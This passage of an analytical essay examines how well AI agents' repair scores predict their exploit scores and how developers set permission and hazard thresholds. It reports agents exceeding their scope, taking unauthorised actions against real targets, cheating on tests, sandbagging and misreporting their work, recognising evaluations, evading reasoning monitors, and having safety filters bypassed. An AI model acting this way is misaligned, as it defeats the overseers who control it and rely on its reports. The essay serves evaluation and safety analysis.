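Both sets of results can be accurate, but they differ on which model is better behaved, and Campbell and Fiske's first condition is that two measures of the same trait should agree substantially. "Staying within scope" may be several tendencies that depend on the situation. Even within AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. It got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted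 in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An agent like this would pass a test of whether it asks first but fail a test of whether it waits for a real answer.

Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Eastern Eye reports that Astra sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, for example because it thought the action harmless. In such cases, it had the knowledge that a test like ETHICS rewards but did not act on it.

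A separate AISI study of cheating in the institute's cyber tests, such as taking prohibited shortcuts, gives no sign that rule-breaking simply grows with ability. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, compared with 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than Opus 4.7 but cheated slightly less. The developer seems to matter more here than ability, which would make sense if conduct depends on how each company trains its models.

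### Persistence and obedience

OpenAI had to weigh ability against conduct when it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, and it cancelled the release planned for October 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits set by its users. It would carry on without asking permission, sometimes by using outside tools or services when this could be unsafe, and it reported less reliably on its own work. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

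Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reports its work. So OpenAI held back a more capable model because of its conduct, which is the kind of decision the proposal calls for. The company gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was.

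The likely cause is that GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Suppose a repair agent lacks the password for a system it needs. A lazy agent gives up, while a persistent one looks for another way in. A benchmark that scores only completed repairs rewards the persistent agent, so training on it could make conduct worse. This complicates the proposal, because measuring conduct could provide information that measuring ability does not, yet improving one in training could still worsen the other.

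A later model suggests that the conflict is manageable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the new model as performing about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those involving agents' work. The model is also one of the two most capable at cyber tasks that OpenAI has released, so greater ability didn't have to bring a general decline in conduct. However, it is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work, and those are one of the things a company would most want to know about after leaving it to make repairs overnight.

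### Dependable attacks

The dependability of a consistent, obedient and honest agent would also be useful in an attack. If an attack has 32 steps and any failure ends it, raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 19% to 72%. Some hazard tests already measure this dependability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one that checks whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end, including planning, adapting and recovering. An overnight repair agent has to do these things too.

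AI attacks on AISI's hardened network have become dependable. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security. Performing well for that many hours would also score well on a reliability test.

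Defenders of the proposal can reply that reliability matters more to an employer than to an attacker. A model that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, but only a 3% chance of succeeding in all five. An attacker may need only one success. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so if failures cost the same, an attacker using a model that succeeds half the time would spend about $336 on average to get one. An employer would find that model unusable for unattended work. The difference is smaller on a defended network, where a failed attempt may alert someone.

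This reply is correct, but it doesn't help the company find an agent that is useful and not yet dangerous. If an attack needs only one attempt to succeed, while unattended work needs nearly every attempt to succeed, models become dangerous before they become dependable. Requiring dependability makes accidents less likely, but it also raises the permission threshold without changing the hazard threshold, so fewer models meet the first while staying below the second.

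Whether good conduct would stop an agent from using its skill for harm depends on who starts the attack. OpenAI distinguishes two routes to severe cyber harm from Astra: malicious people using the model, and the model acting without authorisation. Staying within instructions protects against unauthorised action, but it makes the agent more useful to a malicious user who writes the instructions. To protect against misuse, the agent would also have to refuse harmful jobs, and keep refusing when users try to trick it. *GPT-6.2 System Card* reports that resistance to such tricks had declined in places, and that OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals for high-risk requests in response.

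### Conduct outside the test

A model that behaves well in tests may not behave well in use. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its Astra results, because the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might take more liberties because it believes nothing real is at stake.

AI agents have misbehaved on live systems as well as in simulations. In a cyber exercise that covered seven models and 122 runs, AISI gave agents access to the real internet, and some took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol took two such actions, and AISI has investigated an unauthorised supply-chain attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5. But the agents had received no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet. AISI considers this a possible contributing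 cause, so some apparent misconduct may come from unclear instructions.

Recognising a test is a skill, and this may be the most serious difficulty for the proposal. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Suppose that one model in five would exceed its scope in real use, and that well-behaved models always pass the conduct test. If the test catches 90% of the badly behaved models, a pass lowers the chance that a model will exceed its scope from 20% to about 2%. If more able models recognise the test and it catches only 20% of the badly behaved ones, a pass lowers that chance only to about 17%. The test would then become less informative as models improve, even if conduct were completely independent of ability.

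One response is to make tests more like real work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Such large numbers are necessary because a company needs about 30,000 jobs without a violation to be 95% confident that an agent exceeds its scope in fewer than one job in 10,000. After a month of 200 repair jobs without a violation, a company could rule out only rates above about 1.5%, assuming that future jobs resemble past ones.

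Companies can also limit the damage from bad conduct. AISI suggests that isolating agents from other systems and monitoring them may be necessary in addition to OpenAI's normal safeguards, though it expects both to become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. It also recommends designing tests from past incidents, but these can only detect failures that someone has already seen. A clean record is similarly limited as evidence when a company gives an agent more freedom. A month of repairs without access to live systems is evidence that the agent respects the limits it had, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if it had that access.

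## How permission rules work when the two scores move together

Good conduct in tests isn't enough to decide how much freedom a repair agent should have, so a company also needs a rule based on the agent's capabilities. The simplest rule lets the agent work alone if its repair score is above a permission threshold and restricts it if its exploit score is above a hazard threshold. Both scores are noisy, but they are correlated, so an agent's repair score gives a fair estimate of its exploit score.

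### Predicting one score from the other

Put both scores on the standard scale again, and suppose that they follow a normal distribution with correlation r. Models with a permission score of P then have hazard scores with

average = r × P

spread = √(1 − r²).

At a correlation of 0.8, a model with a permission score of 2 should score about 1.6 on the hazard test, give or take 0.6. If restrictions begin at a hazard score of 1, there is an 84% chance, before anyone runs the test, that they will apply to this model. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected hazard score is 1.0 and the chance is 50%.

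Developers already make inferences of this kind. Anthropic sometimes skips expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people, when a new model doesn't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. It also treats Claude Mythos 5.1, the September 2026 successor to Mythos 5, as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, partly because the model is generally more capable than predecessors it already treated this way. General ability can therefore justify skipping some tests on a weak model or being cautious about a strong one, but it can't show that a strong model is safe, because a high permission score predicts a high hazard score.

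### A hazard score that is too low

Suppose the model with a permission score of 2 scores only 0 on the hazard test. How surprising this is depends on the correlation:

| Correlation | Expected hazard score | Spread | Shortfall at an observed 0 | Models scoring 0 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 1.2 spreads | 1 in 8 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 2.7 spreads | 1 in 260 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 6.1 spreads | practically none |

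An evaluator should ask why an agent has a high permission score and a low hazard score, because anyone who wants autonomy for the agent gains from that result. The scores can diverge without any cheating. A developer may spend months getting the best out of a model on coding tests and only a few days on exploit tests, and that effort affects the scores. On ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 marks for progress towards a working exploit, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 marks, and 12.6 when the test software told it to keep trying each time it stopped early.

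Refusals also lower hazard scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions on one biology test, which made it look less knowledgeable than it was. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual safeguards against harmful answers.

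A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex card, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that the model sometimes did this on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors.

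The correlation lets the evaluator check for deliberate underperformance without direct evidence of it. Anyone who lowers the hazard score must also lower the permission score to avoid detection, which means giving up some autonomy. But this check catches only large underperformance. Suppose the evaluator investigates any hazard score more than two spreads below expectation. At a correlation of 0.8 and a permission score of 2, that means any score below 0.4. A model that would score 1.6 at full effort could score 0.9, just under the hazard threshold of 1, without being investigated. At a correlation of 0.5 and the same permission score, even a hazard score of −0.7 would not be investigated.

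Luck makes a low score less reassuring as well. Suppose the spread of 0.6 comes entirely from real differences in skill, and a single run of the hazard test adds luck with the same spread. If the permission score predicts 1.6 but the result is 0, the best estimate of the model's skill is halfway between, at 0.8, and there is still about a one-in-three chance that the true skill is above the threshold of 1. If four runs average 0, the estimate falls to about 0.3 and the chance to less than 1%. Repeating the test reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for a model that refuses or holds back, because the model will probably do so in every run.

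### When the skill really is missing

The check has a serious drawback. If a developer removed a model's exploitation skill in training and left its repair skill intact, the model would fail the check because the removal worked.

Suppose 100 agents have a permission score of 2. Ninety are ordinary, five have really lost the dangerous skill, and five are hiding it. The last two groups all score 0 or lower on the hazard test. At a correlation of 0.8, the evaluator flags these ten and hardly any others, so about half of the flagged agents come from developers who removed the skill, as a safety regulator would want. At 0.5, the evaluator also flags about eleven ordinary agents, and only five of the about 21 flagged agents are hiding the skill. If flagged agents are restricted, developers have less reason to remove the skill. If removal became common anyway, the correlation would weaken and the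 check would stop working.

Claude Opus 5 shows how hard such a case is to judge from scores. It is about level with Mythos 5 and the newer Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's general index, but its success rate on the Firefox exploits is 52%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 98% for Mythos 5.1. That makes Opus 5 look suspiciously weak. Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training, which could innocently explain the gap, but the scores can't confirm this explanation.

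There are also innocent explanations unrelated to training. CoBench, an internal Anthropic benchmark, tests whether a model can find the causes of problems that the company's engineers once solved. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on it than Opus 5, although it has seemed somewhat better at this kind of work in Anthropic's daily use. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may run shorter investigations for the same token budget.

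An evaluator needs evidence beyond the two scores to tell a missing skill from a hidden one. The most direct evidence would be the developer's training records and a matching model trained without the removal. If the skill is really missing, the model should fail tests in different formats, even when strongly encouraged to succeed. A model that fails easy tasks but solves harder ones that need the same knowledge is more likely to be hiding the skill. Further training can also help distinguish the two, because a model usually recovers a suppressed skill faster than it learns a new one. The model's written reasoning may reveal an intention to underperform, but the results for Astra make the absence of such evidence less convincing than it used to be.

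Outsiders rarely get all of this. For its review of Mythos 5.1, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire, an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff, and ten working days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. That is a good basis for a consistency check, but METR was assessing the model's skill at AI research and stressed that it wasn't verifying whether the model stayed below any particular threshold.

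### Restricting the whole model

If both scores are high and nobody doubts them, the company's bluntest option is to restrict the model for every purpose, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A company can also restrict its own work with the model. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal activities that involved the model and didn't meet stricter security requirements.

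Restricting access to a whole model means that nobody has to work out which requests are dangerous, and people without access have no filter to bypass. But when the two scores correlate strongly, the restricted models are also the best repair agents, so the restriction burdens everyone who only wants their bugs fixed, even though the danger comes from a few users.

### Setting the thresholds apart

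A company can instead set the hazard threshold high enough that some useful models fall below it and stay unrestricted. OpenAI's coding models did so until early 2026. Under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model's cyber capability is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. In the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI called the model very capable at cyber tasks but below High, and predicted that models would cross the threshold soon. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

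OpenAI had studied past cyber attacks that did severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It tests each skill with a different benchmark. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass on all three. OpenAI regards this as necessary but not sufficient for High, so it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. It treated the model as High because it couldn't rule the possibility out. (Fortune (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman describing it more simply as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".)

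The scores behind the decision were close. On the test of whole attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, in eight. The new model succeeded in five scenarios that the old one had failed and failed one that the old one had passed, which could happen by chance about one time in five. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, but on the benchmark for that skill the old model scored 87% and the new one 90%, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts. The new model didn't stand out in Irregular's outside tests either. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had never treated as High, beat it on simulated network attacks by 100% to 86%, though with different software around the model.

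GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessors on Monorepo-Bench, the closest thing to a permission test in the system card, where a model reproduces real changes to OpenAI's own code. If the gain in the attack scenarios was real, the hazard score rose while the permission score stayed about the same, and a company tracking only the permission score would have missed that restrictions were due.

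The burden of proof matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and luck has a spread of 0.3. A cautious rule that restricts a model unless there is 95% confidence that its hazard score is below 1 will start restricting at an observed score of about 0.5. A lenient rule that requires 95% confidence that the score is above 1 will start at about 1.5. Among models with a permission score of 2, at a correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule leaves about 3% unrestricted and the lenient one about 43%. A developer gains from a noisy hazard test under the lenient rule, but has a reason to make the test more precise under the cautious one.

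### Limiting who may use the skill

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to the public despite its High status. It trained the model to refuse requests for harmful actions, monitored conversations, and sent some risky requests to a weaker model. Anyone logged in could use the advanced cyber skills by default, but frequent users had to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

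OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra, which it placed at the next level, Critical, on 1 September 2026. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working exploits without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra used two previously unknown vulnerabilities while solving the new version. Experts then watched the model break out of a hardened browser.

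Two days after the designation, OpenAI began releasing Astra. It reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version could review code for security but not create exploits. An engineer could therefore use Astra as a repair agent, though it would probably be a little worse at the job because it couldn't confirm flaws by exploiting them.

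Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the clearest case because they are the same model with different safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were. A quick detector screens Fable 5.1's internal activity for anything related to cyber work, and a second model decides whether to block what the detector flags. When it blocks something, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic says this happens so consistently on its hazard tests that Fable 5.1 scores almost the same as Opus 4.8. At that level, Fable 5.1 would produce about 22 working Firefox exploits in 250 trials, while the same model without the filters produced 245.

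So Fable 5.1 would fail the consistency check, and the suspicion would be correct, because the model still has the skill. The filtered score is relevant to misuse by ordinary customers, while the unfiltered score is relevant if someone steals the model, gets round the filters or has privileged access.

These cases suggest that developers restrict access when they haven't separated the useful skill from the dangerous one. Access rules can make distinctions that no training method could. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, although both tasks take much of the same skill. The rule sorts people by what they are likely to have, since defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't. Claude Security, a product for business customers, restricts the task instead. It uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and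 suggest patches, which a person then reviews, so customers benefit from the restricted skill without the agent acting on it alone.

Developers can also move these lines without changing the model. Fable 5 blocked searches for flaws in source code. Its successor allows them, even though it is better at exploiting flaws. If a filter proves too strict or too weak, Anthropic can correct it within days, whereas retraining takes far longer.

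Filters make mistakes, and people can get round them. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex caught 89% of the risky answers, but only 24% of the answers it flagged were risky. AISI developed a general method of bypassing that monitor in about ten hours. Fable 5.1 held up better, as contractors spent 74 hours on it without getting a complete exploit from it alone. In four sessions, they did get one with the help of a weaker model, mostly by asking Fable 5.1 for harmless-looking pieces, such as fixes and small utilities. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have managed as much unaided. Still, the attempts show that some pieces of an attack are ordinary repair work, so the overlap between repair and exploitation is a problem for filters as well as for training.

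### When autonomy is the hazard

Limiting who may use a skill helps when the danger comes from outsiders, but not when it comes from the developer's own use of the agent, as it does with automated AI research.

For AI self-improvement, the permission test and the hazard test are nearly the same. OpenAI sets its High threshold at the level of a good mid-career research engineer. One of the two tests it uses to check for this is Monorepo-Bench, which a software company could also use as a permission test. As the correlation r between the two scores approaches 1, the spread of one score given the other, √(1 − r²), approaches zero. The hazard test then stops adding information, and a developer can't expect a model to score high on the permission test and low on the hazard test.

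A company might still find a usable band, because AI research takes more than good engineering. METR found that Mythos 5.1 was especially strong on tasks with clear, frequent feedback, but below expert level on tasks that depend on judgement and open-ended reasoning. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Software repair provides such feedback, since test suites show whether a fix works, so an agent could be excellent at repair and still unable to run a research programme. A company would learn more from a hazard test focused on judgement than from another coding benchmark.

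One of the two conditions in Anthropic's threshold is that AI dramatically speeds up progress. Anthropic checks this by looking for a sustained doubling of the pace, not by testing the model. An agent with poor judgement might contribute to that doubling by taking over enough routine engineering. Anthropic sees no such doubling so far, but warns that its indicators lag and that it would struggle to measure a very recent acceleration.

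Permission is itself part of another danger that Anthropic tracks. Anthropic worries about AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. Only the last of these is a property of the model. The repair agent acquires the other two when a company stops checking its work and gives it the credentials for live systems, which makes it more dangerous even though its test scores haven't changed.

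OpenAI's rules combine the two kinds of score. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI said that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require safeguards for internal use only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It also admitted that it had no robust tests of such autonomy and relied on substitutes such as the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench. So customers might grant a model permission based on the same test that OpenAI used to help decide whether a restriction applied.

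The clarification may well reflect what OpenAI always intended, but it appeared in the same document as the first model it affected. Stelling and colleagues found that companies have sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification when revising their frameworks. They scored Anthropic's framework highest, at only 34% of the available marks. Outsiders trying to predict when a high score will lead to a restriction can't assume the published rule will stay the same.

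By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra's combination of cyber skill and autonomy required safeguards inside the company. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring all work in which the model uses tools, keeping people on call to stop it, and requiring each version to pass an alignment test before staff can use it. Because the users are trusted employees, the controls apply to the agent's actions rather than to the person making the request.

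OpenAI has not made its agents less independent in response to the danger. On 29 September, it updated the card with a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Its public products use a similar monitoring system, which the company warns may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. A repair agent that stops at two in the morning then has to wait for an engineer, even though its permission score was supposed to let it work unsupervised.
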